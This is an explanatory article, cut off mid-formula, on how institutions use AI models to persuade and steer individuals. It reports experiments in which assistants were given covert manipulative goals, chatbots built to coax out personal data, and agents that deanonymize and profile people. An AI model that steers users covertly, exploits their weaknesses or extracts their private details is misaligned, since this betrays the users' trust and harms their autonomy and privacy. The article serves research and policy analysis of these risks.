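# AI-enabled persuasion and behavioural steering of individuals by institutions

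## What persuasion, manipulation and steering mean, and how they are measured

AI-enabled persuasion is the use of AI models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots, to change what people believe or do. Companies, governments and political campaigns can use these models to hold separate conversations with millions of people, often drawing on records about each person. It is unclear how far this lets institutions lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and the evidence seems mixed. In experiments, one conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade can shift opinion a good deal, but studies of ordinary use have so far found small effects.

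Suppose a shopper asks an online store's assistant to help her choose a laptop. The store makes more money on one model, which has a superb screen and a weak battery. The assistant asks how much she cares about screen quality, she says it matters to her, and the assistant recommends that model. The assistant never asks about battery life, which matters more to her because she works on trains. Nothing it wrote was false, and the recommendation follows from her answer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a synthetic test of this arrangement, without real customers. Only the choice of questions favours the sponsored product, and the component that makes the final recommendation has no information about sponsorship.

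*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) contrasts a general-purpose assistant, which is supposed to help its user reach an informed decision, with a brand's own assistant, which is there to help the merchant. The two aims often coincide when the product suits the user, but when it doesn't, the user has little information to judge by. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) similarly argues that people who use one assistant for a long time cannot reliably tell whether every reply serves them or the developer's interest in keeping them engaged. That conflict of interest exists even if no one is harmed, just as a financial adviser on commission has one even when the advice is good.

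### Three words for influence

Persuasion here means changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) limits the word to giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts this with manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, treats manipulation as one part of persuasion and calls the open, reason-giving part rational persuasion. The broad sense is more practical for reading experiments, because researchers usually cannot tell from a measured change in opinion alone whether a good argument or a trick caused it.

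Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, hiding its purpose or exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, though its exact boundary is disputed. Coercion, by contrast, works by taking away someone's acceptable alternatives, for instance by threatening their job, and the victim knows what is happening.

Behavioural steering is shaping what people do through what a system says, ranks, omits or sets as the default, with or without argument. A related idea is Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's "nudge", a change in how options are laid out that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding anything or much changing the economic incentives. An example is a cafeteria putting healthier food at eye level. Steering is not always sinister, and some of it is unavoidable, since a store has to list some laptop first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*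 (2018) argues that this does not justify all steering. Passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into one another, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

### What makes influence manipulative

Whether the laptop store manipulated its customer depends on the definition of manipulation. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as fundamentally hidden influence. Suppose a man loves martinis but worries about his weight. His friends, who know this, post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink. The articles may be accurate, and he may approve of his decision. On this account, his friends have still manipulated him, because their plan shaped his choice without his knowledge. Openly tempting him with martinis would not be manipulation,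 because he could see what they were doing and take it into account when deciding.

Sunstein objects that every influence is partly hidden. Few smokers, for example, could name the psychological mechanism behind a graphic warning on a cigarette packet. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on reliable assumptions about why things are in front of them, and that hidden influence defeats those assumptions. A smoker correctly assumes that the health authorities want her to smoke less, whereas the laptop shopper presumably assumes, wrongly, that the assistant picks its questions to find out what she needs. The store therefore manipulated her, provided that somebody there intended the questions to work this way.

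Others have said that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers little besides hypnosis and the popular idea of subliminal advertising. It also excludes the store's behaviour, because the shopper reasoned quite well from the information she had. If the definition is broadened to every non-rational influence, it covers far too much, including wearing a smart suit to a job interview. Some later versions define manipulation as damaging a person's reasoning rather than bypassing it. Moti Gorin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", which fits the store because its questions tracked its profit margin instead.

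Other accounts define manipulation in terms of vulnerability. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulating people means influencing them by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness.

These accounts classify guilt trips differently. A subscriber might ask a company's assistant to cancel her plan and be told that the small team behind the product will be heartbroken, after everything they have done for her. She sees what the message is for, but feels guilty anyway and keeps the plan. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation. They would say she merely acted on a bad reason if she could have resisted, and was coerced if she could not. On Rudinow's definition it is clearly manipulation, because the message plays on a weakness. The bypassing-reason test gives no clear answer until someone decides which appeals to emotion count as appeals to reason, which is roughly the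 question the test was meant to answer.

The working definition above follows Rudinow in counting influence as manipulation if it either hides its purpose or exploits a weakness, even openly. This definition doesn't explain what the two kinds of manipulation have in common, but that seems acceptable for reading the evidence, since researchers already mix them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, yet the tactics flagged by its prototype software include flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority, which users can see on the screen.

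The idea that manipulation requires intent is harder to apply when software does the influencing. An algorithm might try many versions of a screen and keep whichever makes people buy. It could well settle on one that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it, even though no person did. One can deny that this is manipulation, drop the requirement of intent, or use the word "manipulation" in a looser sense. Michael Klenk proposes that manipulators are negligent, in that they influence people while disregarding whether their method reveals any reasons to them. This account seems to fit institutions best, because a company that lets software maximise sales and never asks how it does so is negligent in this way.

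Influence can be manipulative without leading to a harmful outcome. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) distinguishes process harm, which manipulative means do to a person's autonomy or cognitive integrity, from outcome harm, which comes from the result of the persuasion. Honest argument can also cause outcome harm. Outcome harm is hard to measure because it requires a baseline. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) notes that using a person's initial state as the baseline amounts to assuming that any significant change of mind is harmful.

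### What the institution has over the individual

Cognitive advantage is an institution's lead over an individual in information, skill, speed, memory and the ability to test what works. Part of that lead is data about the person, such as records of purchases, locations and clicks. The legal scholar Ryan Calo has described how firms can keep increasing this data by using small nudges to get people to disclose more, then using the disclosures to improve the nudges.

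Language models have changed skill and speed the most. The assistant compares laptops all day, which the shopper does only every few years, and it can answer any doubt she raises within seconds. Memory adds to this advantage, because the store's system may still hold what she typed in March even if she has forgotten it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) notes that commercial chatbots often draw on earlier exchanges and on inferences about the user. A user model is what a system has stored or inferred about one person and uses to predict that person's responses.

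Companies also experiment on users through A/B testing, in which they show different versions of a message or screen to different groups and keep the version that performs better. In 2012 Facebook altered what more than 689,000 users saw, without their knowledge, to learn whether this affected their emotions. Platforms can learn from far more people than a salesman can, and data on whole populations can reveal tendencies that individuals cannot see in themselves.

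Finally, the institution controls the interface. Uber's app has shown drivers maps that blend current demand with predicted demand, and has greeted drivers trying to log off with messages such as that they were $10 short of earning $330. Susser and colleagues judge the maps manipulative because they mislead drivers. They do not consider the messages manipulative, because drivers can see what they are for and everyone gets much the same ones. They add that the same messages would be manipulative if the company secretly used data about a driver's bills to time them.

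### Where an operator can intervene

The operator is whoever runs an assistant for its users, whether or not they developed the underlying model. An operator can bias the assistant's advice in several places.

The easiest way to steer a model is to edit its system prompt, the written instructions that it receives along with the conversation and that the user normally does not see. An edit applies to every conversation from then on. Akbulut and colleagues used system prompts to give a model covert goals, in some conditions with a list of manipulative tactics and in others without one. Velez and colleagues wrote a subtler prompt, which told the model to raise one economic policy in passing, where it fit, and at most once in a relevant conversation. A far less subtle case occurred in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide"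 in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers train it further to shape its behaviour, for instance by rewarding replies that people rate highly. This post-training can slant the model itself, so reading the system prompt would not reveal the slant. Developers can also introduce a slant by accident. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, and it cites studies in which researchers made models more persuasive by rewarding them directly for convincing people.

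Memory lets an operator treat people differently. Someone decides what the system stores about a shopper and which of those notes the model receives when she returns. A note like "works on trains" would help her, while "buys quickly when stock is low" would help the store.

Many assistants retrieve and rank results from a catalogue or the web, and the model writes its answer from them. An operator who reorders the results or leaves some out can change the advice without changing the model, even if the model summarises what it receives faithfully. Suggested questions on the home screen can similarly influence what users ask.

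Different companies may supply the model, the search system and the memory. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) observes that this makes it hard to establish who controlled a given decision. A shopper who notices that the advice is biased will probably not find out where the bias came from.

### How to read the results

Using these levers does not prove that anyone's mind changes. Susser and colleagues call manipulation a success concept, meaning that it happens only if it works, which is also true of deceiving but not of lying. Researchers therefore measure both how often a model uses manipulative cues, which Akbulut and colleagues call propensity, and how far people's beliefs or behaviour shift, which they call efficacy. In their experiments, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

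An invented example shows how to read efficacy figures. The laptop store wants to know whether its assistant can raise customers' opinion of the extended warranty. It randomly assigns 2,000 customers to two equal groups. The control group gets the ordinary assistant, and the other group gets an assistant instructed in its system prompt to praise the warranty whenever the subject comes up. All the customers rate the warranty's value from 0 to 100 at the start and again after one month.

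| | Ordinary assistant (control) | Assistant with the instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating before | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Average rating after | 43 | 46 | 3 points |
| Share who bought the warranty | 20% | 22% | 2 percentage points |

The treated customers' ratings rose by 6 points, but the effect is 3, because the control group's ratings rose by 3 without any instruction, perhaps because a hot summer killed a lot of batteries. Chance also affects the estimate. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people spread around the average, of 25 points. With 1,000 customers in each group, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects consistent with the data, runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points. For purchases it runs from about −1.6 to 5.6 percentage points, which includes zero, so the store could not be sure that it had sold any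 extra warranties.

Dividing the effect by the standard deviation gives 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12 standard deviations. This unit measures the size of a shift relative to the ordinary differences between people. Researchers use it to compare studies that have different scales.

Suppose that only half of the treated customers discussed warranties. The 3 points are the intent-to-treat effect, an average over everyone assigned to the slanted assistant, including those who never met the slant. If the instruction had no effect on customers who didn't discuss warranties, its average effect on those who did was 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 points. Comparing the customers who discussed warranties with the whole control group would be a mistake, because people who ask about warranties probably like them more to begin with.

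The store's accountant needs the 3, while someone who wants to know how persuasive the assistant is once the subject comes up needs the 6. In a typical survey experiment, researchers pay people to have the persuasive conversation, so nearly everyone assigned to it receives it and the two figures are almost equal. In ordinary use they can differ widely. Over the eight weeks that Velez and colleagues studied, only 60% of the people assigned to the slanted assistant had any conversation that mentioned the policy. A small effect in ordinary use may come from weak persuasion, rare exposure, or both.

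Studies also differ in what they give their control groups. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read slanted information cards, so the experiment measured the effect of a conversation beyond that of slanted reading. This should be smaller than the effect measured against a control group that read nothing. Velez and colleagues gave their control group the same assistant without the instruction.

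Percentage points can also measure very different things. Bengio and colleagues' table of results from the literature lists errors people made in a task alongside changes in how much they agreed with a policy. Even a ten-point shift on an agreement scale is modest. Simon compares it to a person mildly opposed to beer becoming lukewarm about it. An average shift of ten points can also mean that a few people moved a long way and most did not move. The same change can look larger on a yes-or-no question if many people start close to the line between yes and no. Velez and colleagues report one result as about half a point on a five-point scale and as 21 percentage points when each person is counted as a vote for or against.

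## Theoretical arguments that institutions could steer individuals, and arguments that they could not

Most of the case for concern is older than today's chatbots and began in consumer law. In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar coined the term "market manipulation" for the way companies exploit shoppers' predictable mistakes, such as seeing $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. They added that if exploiting these mistakes is profitable, firms may have little choice, because a firm that refuses could lose its customers to competitors.

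Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, conceded that the effects had so far been small. A shopper might pay slightly too much or buy something on impulse, and firms gained little from it. Calo expected this to change because people increasingly shop through devices and software designed by others. Sellers can then record what each customer looked at and almost bought, redesign every part of the encounter, and choose when to approach customers instead of waiting for them to walk in, as an ordinary shop must. For example, a doughnut shop with the right data could wait until a man who is trying to stop snacking is least likely to resist, and then text him.

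Calo also thought that firms would find weaknesses nobody had described. Psychologists had documented several dozen biases, mostly by testing hypotheses on volunteers. Software that searches millions of purchase records doesn't need a hypothesis, so it might find thousands of biases, including some unique to one person. Whether there are that many worth exploiting has to be tested, and Calo's own history of the subject gives some reason for caution. Subliminal advertising caused such alarm that the US Federal Communications Commission twice considered whether it was against the public interest, but the James Vicary experiments that helped make it famous were discredited.

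### The closed loop

A firm that can watch how people respond can adjust what it does next. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, illustrates this by comparing a speed hump with Google Maps. The speed hump is a static nudge that slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, suggests another based on the car's position and the traffic. Yeung calls such personal, continuously updated nudges hypernudges. What a person sees next depends on their own behaviour and on trends across the population. The operator also keeps the data and can use it for other purposes. A speed hump acts on one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once.

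In engineering terms, the speed hump is open-loop and Google Maps is closed-loop. As *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* explains, an open-loop system cannot change its plan in response to results, so someone else has to improve it. A closed-loop system can detect how well its actions are working and adjust them. In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet applied this idea to social media, arguing that a company that both observes its users and decides what they see can keep changing their feeds until they behave as the company wants. A chatbot can observe and adjust within one conversation. If the laptop store's assistant praises the screen and the shopper asks about the price, its next message can offer monthly payments.

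This seems to describe correctly what the technology allows, but it does not show how much the loop can influence anyone. Google Maps works well partly because the driver chose the destination and wants the corrections, and partly because it can measure success accurately by tracking the car's location. A platform trying to change someone's views on immigration has neither advantage. It can count clicks and purchases within seconds, but a change of belief may take months to appear in its data, if it ever does. Language models narrow this measurement gap somewhat, since they can easily estimate people's attitudes from what they type.

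An operator can also learn only so much from one person. In the warranty example, 1,000 customers per group were too few to confirm a rise in purchases from 20% to 22%. The laptop store would need about 6,500 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A large store can run that test on its customers as a whole, but not on one shopper who buys a laptop every few years. The store would mostly learn what works on people in general, or on a certain type of person, and then have to guess which type she is. This limit is weaker for habits like scrolling, because one person can supply thousands of observations in a month.

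### Why small advantages might matter

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, extends the worry from shopping to politics and ideology. The tools include software for testing messages, feeds that select people's news, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader on what to say next. Kokotajlo forecast that the tools would improve slowly, that defences would improve too, and that society's collective reasoning would get worse, though not massively, and not to the point of mass brainwashing.

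Even a gradual shift could matter if advantages compound. Suppose each person who receives a movement's message passes it on to 10% more people than before. By the tenth round of sharing, the message reaches about 2.6 times as many people as it would have otherwise. A movement that grows this way also gets more money and data, which it can use to build better tools. Kokotajlo expects people to use the tools on themselves too, to strengthen beliefs they already hold, and defences against persuasion are not much help to people who do this.

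Some AI safety researchers argue that persuasiveness is easier to train than accuracy. A developer can train a model to convince people by asking them afterwards whether they were convinced, but training it to explain things correctly requires experts who can tell whether an explanation is right. This is one reason training on human feedback could accidentally reward manipulation.

### What rulers would do with cheap persuasion

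Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, assumes that elites can pay to change public opinion and asks which changes they would want. In the paper's mathematical model, a ruling elite prefers one of two policies in each period, depending on circumstances that may change, and can enact it only with majority support. Large shifts in opinion cost the elite disproportionately more than small ones.

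As an invented example, suppose that getting its way is worth 1 to the elite, and that moving a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². The elite will then move at most 20% of the public, because 25 × 0.2² = 1. If this is the last period and 35% of people support its policy, it will persuade the further 15 percentage points needed to reach 50%, at a cost of about 0.56. If only 25% support the policy, the elite will give up, because persuading another 25 points would cost about 1.56. If AI cuts the cost to 4*x*², the elite will move up to 50% of the public, so it can overcome even near-unanimous opposition.

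An elite that looks further ahead has a reason to want a divided public. It may want to switch policies next year, and if opinion is almost evenly split, it will only have to persuade a few people. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this position will either leave opinion alone or push it towards an even split. It pushes faster when persuasion is cheaper. Kunievsky uses "polarisation" to mean how evenly opinion is split, whether or not the two sides dislike each other.

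The result changes if two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly divided public is then convenient for the next government too, so the current one may prefer to move opinion just far enough that its rival would not find it worth reversing. With a cost of 25*x*², that means support of 70% or 30%. With a cost of 4*x*², it means unanimity. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, expensive persuasion can keep society cohesive for this reason, while cheap persuasion drives it back towards an even split because neither side can make its changes last. Opinion can therefore differ from what it would have been without persuasion, even when the persuaders compete.

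All of this assumes that elites can shift public opinion if they spend enough. Kunievsky sets aside whether persuasion succeeds in practice, so the model is better evidence about elites' incentives than about their ability to persuade.

### The arithmetic of targeting

Calo and Yeung both rely heavily on personalisation, meaning choosing or writing a message to suit what is known about one recipient. How much it can add depends on how differently people respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that message A moves half the public 6 points and message B moves them 2, while the other half responds the opposite way. Sending everyone the same message moves people 4 points on average. Sending each person the message that moves them more raises the average to 6. If the sender picks that message 75% of the time, the average is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 points.

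| | Better message moves people 6 points, worse one 2 | Better message moves people 5 points, worse one 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One message for everyone | 4 | 4.5 |
| Targeting that is right 75% of the time | 5 | 4.75 |
| Perfect targeting | 6 | 5 |

In the right-hand column, even a perfect user model adds only half a point. With two groups of equal size, the gain from targeting is (*a* − *b*) × (*q* − ½), where *a* is the effect of the better message for a person, *b* is the effect of the worse one, and *q* is the share of people who get the better one. If *a* and *b* are nearly the same, an institution gains almost nothing from targeting, even if it knows everything about everyone.

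Targeting can even do worse than sending everyone the same message. Suppose 80% of people respond better to message A and, as before, the better message for a person has an effect of 6 points and the other has an effect of 2. Sending A to everyone gains an average of 5.2 points, while targeting that is right 75% of the time gains 5. The same reasoning applies to timing. Knowing when the dieter is hungry helps a lot only if a text at that moment works much better than a text at noon.

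There is some reason to expect large differences between people in what persuades them. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a model trained on average preferences fits nobody well. If 60% of the people who rate its replies like directness and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct and serves the minority badly. But someone might well find a blunt answer irritating and still believe it, so differences in what people like need not be differences in what persuades them. In the largest experiment that Simon discusses, tailoring replies to people's attitudes and demographics made the replies little more persuasive.

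### How much reaches the public

A message's effect on the people who receive it is only one part of its effect on a population. A simple formula is:

total influence = share of people exposed × effect when exposed × share of the effect that lasts

The numbers in this table are invented, and the results are in points averaged over the whole population.

| | Share exposed | Effect when exposed | Share that lasts | Total influence |
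|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid experiment, measured immediately | 100% | 10 points | 100% | 10 points |
| Campaign chatbot that voters must seek out | 2% | 10 points | 40% | 0.08 points |
| Slight slant in an assistant people already use | 50% | 2 points | 40% | 0.4 points |

The campaign chatbot is exactly as persuasive as the one in the experiment but has less than a hundredth of its total influence. The slanted assistant has five times the campaign chatbot's total influence, although it is much less persuasive. An institution may therefore gain more by reaching more people than by improving its arguments.

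The formula is rough. People who seek out a campaign's chatbot probably agree with it already, so it could affect them less than it affects volunteers in an experiment. Repeated conversations might reinforce each other or might just annoy people. A small total can still matter. If the 0.4 percentage points were a change in vote share, they would amount to 40,000 votes in an election with ten million voters, which is enough to decide a close one.

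### Reasons to expect resistance

People are probably harder to persuade than the case for concern implies. For most of human history, people who were easily talked out of their food or savings by strangers would have fared badly, so evolution has presumably given us some ability to judge who is talking to us and what they want. On this view, a short conversation with an untrusted party should rarely change an important decision. Friends and partners seem to have more influence, perhaps because we trust them and spend so much time with them.

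An assistant could acquire both advantages. Its user can check a recipe by cooking it and code by running it. If the assistant is right about such things for a year, she may trust it on pensions and tariffs, where she can't easily check. That trust is reasonable, but a dishonest operator could exploit it. Her vigilance may not help, because it works best against claims that look false or speakers who look self-interested. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that there may be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and gives the selective use of facts as an example. The laptop shopper, for instance, could have checked every sentence the assistant wrote and found no errors.

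Attention is a more serious obstacle, at least for political campaigns. Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. AI makes the conversation very cheap, but on these figures the whole job becomes only 25% to 52% cheaper. That is a useful saving for a campaign, but much smaller than the 84% fall in the invented example of Kunievsky's model above. A company whose assistant people already open every morning, however, doesn't have to buy their attention.

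Customers can leave a store whose assistant recommends bad laptops, and the store will also get returns and angry reviews. This should discourage advice that customers soon discover to be bad, but it protects them much less against a slight bias, because a shopper who ends up with a weak battery may blame herself for not thinking of it. Switching assistants also means losing whatever the old one has remembered about her, and if Hanson and Kysar are right about competition, competing stores may bias their advice too.

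Technology can also help the customer. Calo gives the example of a shopper who scans a bar code to compare prices, and points out that detailed transaction records could make fraud easier to detect and reverse. A shopper could now also have her own AI assistant question the store's, and hers might well ask about something she would have overlooked.

### Rival persuaders and their suppliers

Sceptics can also argue that competing persuaders will cancel one another out. If two parties each use AI to move the same voters 5 points in opposite directions, the net effect is zero. This is plausible for an election in which voters hear from both sides. But someone who asks an AI assistant about tariffs usually gets one answer and no rebuttal, and has little reason to ask a second assistant if the first answer seems sensible.

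Competing efforts at persuasion also need tools of similar quality to cancel each other out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that contests now decided by reasoning and rhetorical skill could instead depend on access to the most powerful AI. A campaign with the best model might then beat a rival with a stronger case and more talented advocates.

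In that situation, whoever supplies the model would have a lot of power. If both campaigns rented the same model, the supplier could secretly make it 20% less effective for one of them. That campaign would then move voters 4 points instead of 5, giving its opponent a net gain of one point. The weakened campaign would struggle to notice, because it sees only its own results and may conclude that its policies are unpopular. The supplier could get a similar advantage for its favourite without changing the model's replies, by charging the other campaign more or giving it new versions later. It might also learn from both campaigns' conversations which arguments work. The shopper who brings her own assistant to the store has the same problem if one company supplies both her assistant and the store's.

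A supplier has less of this power when campaigns can choose among several comparable models or run a good one on their own computers. A suspicious campaign could also ask the model to argue for each side and compare the results. This would reveal a model that argues worse for one side no matter who asks, but would miss one that argues worse for both sides when the request comes from the campaign's account.

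## Measurements of what a model can learn about a person

An institution gains from targeting only if it can tell which message suits which person, which requires a user model. Suppose the laptop store builds one. Its system collects what the shopper types and clicks, and perhaps what she has posted elsewhere. From this it infers things she never told it, for example that she travels for work and is short of money. It stores these inferences, uses them to predict how she would respond to an offer of monthly payments, and then chooses what to say.

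Researchers have tested models' inferences about personal attributes much more than their predictions of behaviour, probably because it is easier to check someone's age than whether they would have accepted an offer they never received.

### Inferring traits from ordinary text

People reveal a lot about themselves by accident. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a Reddit user who hinted at his height by worrying about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car.

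In 2023, Staab and colleagues gave language models real Reddit profiles and asked them to infer attributes such as location, income and sex. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and their top three guesses included the right answer up to 95% of the time. People doing the same work cost about 100 times as much and took 240 times as long. A few months later, *Language Models Model Us* found that GPT-3.5, a weak model by today's standards, could infer demographic details about writers from their essays alone.

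Accuracy figures like these need a baseline. If 70% of a forum's users are men, software that always guesses "male" will be right 70% of the time without reading any posts. Guessing someone's city is much harder, so an average over several attributes can hide which guesses were easy and which were impressive.

In most of the early tests, models filled in a fixed list of attributes. Du and colleagues instead built AutoProfiler, which looks for any personal information. One AI agent plans the work, a second downloads the user's posts ten at a time, and a third extracts personal details, recording the evidence for each and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A fourth agent merges these details into the profile and resolves contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts remain.

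The researchers ran AutoProfiler on Reddit users who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. It inferred about 86 attributes per person, including health conditions and relationships, and was 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper than human profilers. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of its inferences and agreed with every one that had a confidence score of 4 or 5, about 98% of the sample. But the users were pseudonymous, so the checkers could presumably judge only whether the posts supported an inference, and would have accepted one based on a user's lie.

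Researchers can avoid this problem by testing models on invented people. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on synthetic social media profiles with 12 private attributes each. One model analysed the text, another the images, and a third combined their findings. The models were faster and more accurate than human judges. The correct answers are certain in such a test, but an invented profile may contain clearer clues than a real one because somebody wrote it to fit those attributes.

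### Putting a name to the text

Inferences are more useful to an institution if it can link them to a real person, because it can then combine them with purchase records, a voter file or other data it holds. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this kind of identification on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. The process cost $1 to $4 per person.

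People who link their forum account to their CV make little effort to hide, and Lermen and colleagues warn that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. In another test, they matched Hacker News accounts against a set of LinkedIn profiles. When the system was set to guess only when it would be right 99% of the time, it found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. In a harder test, which linked Reddit users' accounts across different film forums, the system found only 2.8% of the matches at the same accuracy.

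Some models can recognise a writer without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts with no web access and no list of candidates. It identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews from a machine learning conference. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. The model can do this because it saw other writing by the same people in training, so deleting old posts does not help against existing models.

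This method fails on people who have published little. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by authors it did not know. A store could identify a prolific blogger this way, but probably not the laptop shopper, unless she writes a lot in public.

The most detailed profiles so far come from Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*. Their agent investigated consenting volunteers using only sources that anyone can query online. It answered intrusive questions about family, relationships and location as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. It worked out one volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name. For another, it pieced together two overlapping relationship timelines, exposing an affair he thought he had hidden well.

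According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the agent wrote dossiers averaging 12,800 words on about 140 people. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. This is a better check than the one on AutoProfiler because the readers knew the truth about themselves, though a few startling discoveries might have made them more forgiving of less interesting mistakes.

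Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled investigator could have found most of this before, so the main change is in cost. Identifying ten million people at $1 to $4 each would cost $10 million to $40 million. Full dossiers on all of them, at about $100 each, would cost about $1 billion. That is too much for most campaigns, and $100 is more than Chen and colleagues estimate it costs to persuade one voter with a language model. Dossiers currently make more sense when the target is a judge, a journalist or a very rich customer. An assistant that people already talk to can learn about them much more cheaply, because they supply the text themselves.

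### Asking for more

A chatbot can also prompt users to reveal personal information. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots instructed to collect personal data. Some asked directly, some told users how they would benefit from sharing, and some offered something in return, such as sympathy. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* reports that users revealed up to 12.5 times more personal information. This is the largest increase and gives little indication of the typical one. The researchers built the chatbots from off-the-shelf models, including Mistral and Llama, so a company could copy them without special technology.

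The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied how well AI models extract information that people have a reason to withhold. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, by Gausen, describes games with 16,000 participants, who had an incentive to keep information from their conversation partner if it was an AI. Gausen calls the models superhuman at extracting it. But most people chatting to a friendly assistant are not guarding a secret. The incentive also depended on the partner being an AI, so a model might win either by asking good questions or by passing for a human. A store's assistant that everyone knows to be software can rely only on its questions.

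In another of the institute's games, which is closer to the store's situation, a questioner tries to work out a personal fact that the other player is hiding. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists this kind of inference among the abilities the institute has demonstrated in models.

Models do much worse at extracting information from each other. In *AIDG* (2026), one model tried to extract a secret from another, and the model guarding the secret won 87% of games in one format and 85% in the other. This doesn't show that people are safe, because the guarding model has its instructions in its context throughout, while a shopper talking about laptops may not notice that her income has come up.

 

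Guessing and asking for confirmation worked 7.75 times better than asking blindly. The same method would suit a store. If it remarks that a shopper must travel a lot, either a yes or a correction is informative. The models were almost equally good at guarding secrets but differed widely at extracting them, so a company might gain a good deal by switching to a model that is better at extracting them.

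### Memory and storage

Gârbacea describes several ways to store what a system has learned about a user. The simplest is to put notes or past conversations into the prompt. This requires no change to the model, but a long history will not fit, so the system must summarise it and lose detail. A company can also store an embedding, a list of numbers that places people with similar preferences close together. It could then guess a new customer's tastes from those of the customers nearest to her. A third method trains a small set of extra model weights for each user.

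The shopper could read only the notes. If the store shows her a page of "things we remember about you", she can correct the line about trains, but an embedding or a set of weights would mean nothing to her.

Chatbot memory is an unusually rich source of data because people add to it while getting help with something else. Over a year, someone might ask the same assistant about a rash, a letter to her landlord and a job application. She would be unlikely to tell a laptop store any of this, but a company that runs the assistant and also owns a shop or sells advertising has an obvious use for it.

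Some assistants also receive information that the user did not type. *User awareness in frontier models* notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives the model the email address of the user's account. Models can also find names in personal files and in the settings of Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes.

Information an assistant stores about a user can leak to third parties. *InferPriv* (2026) tested five models that had access to sensitive facts about their users and wrote routine messages for them. An assistant might, for example, reschedule a meeting around a weekly clinic appointment without mentioning the clinic, and the recipient could still guess the reason. Leakage through such clues was on average 16.8 percentage points higher than outright disclosure, even when the recipient made only one guess per reply. Instructions to protect privacy helped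 only partly. In one set of tests, they cut outright disclosure to zero, but leakage through clues stayed between 21% and 25%.

### Estimates inside the model

A model may estimate characteristics of its user even if nobody asks it to and no database stores the result. Researchers look for these estimates in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. They use a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input.

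To build a probe for age, researchers collect conversations with users of known age groups, run them through the model and save the activations. They then fit a set of weights for each group. If *h* is the list of activations, the score for group *k* is

score for *k* = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

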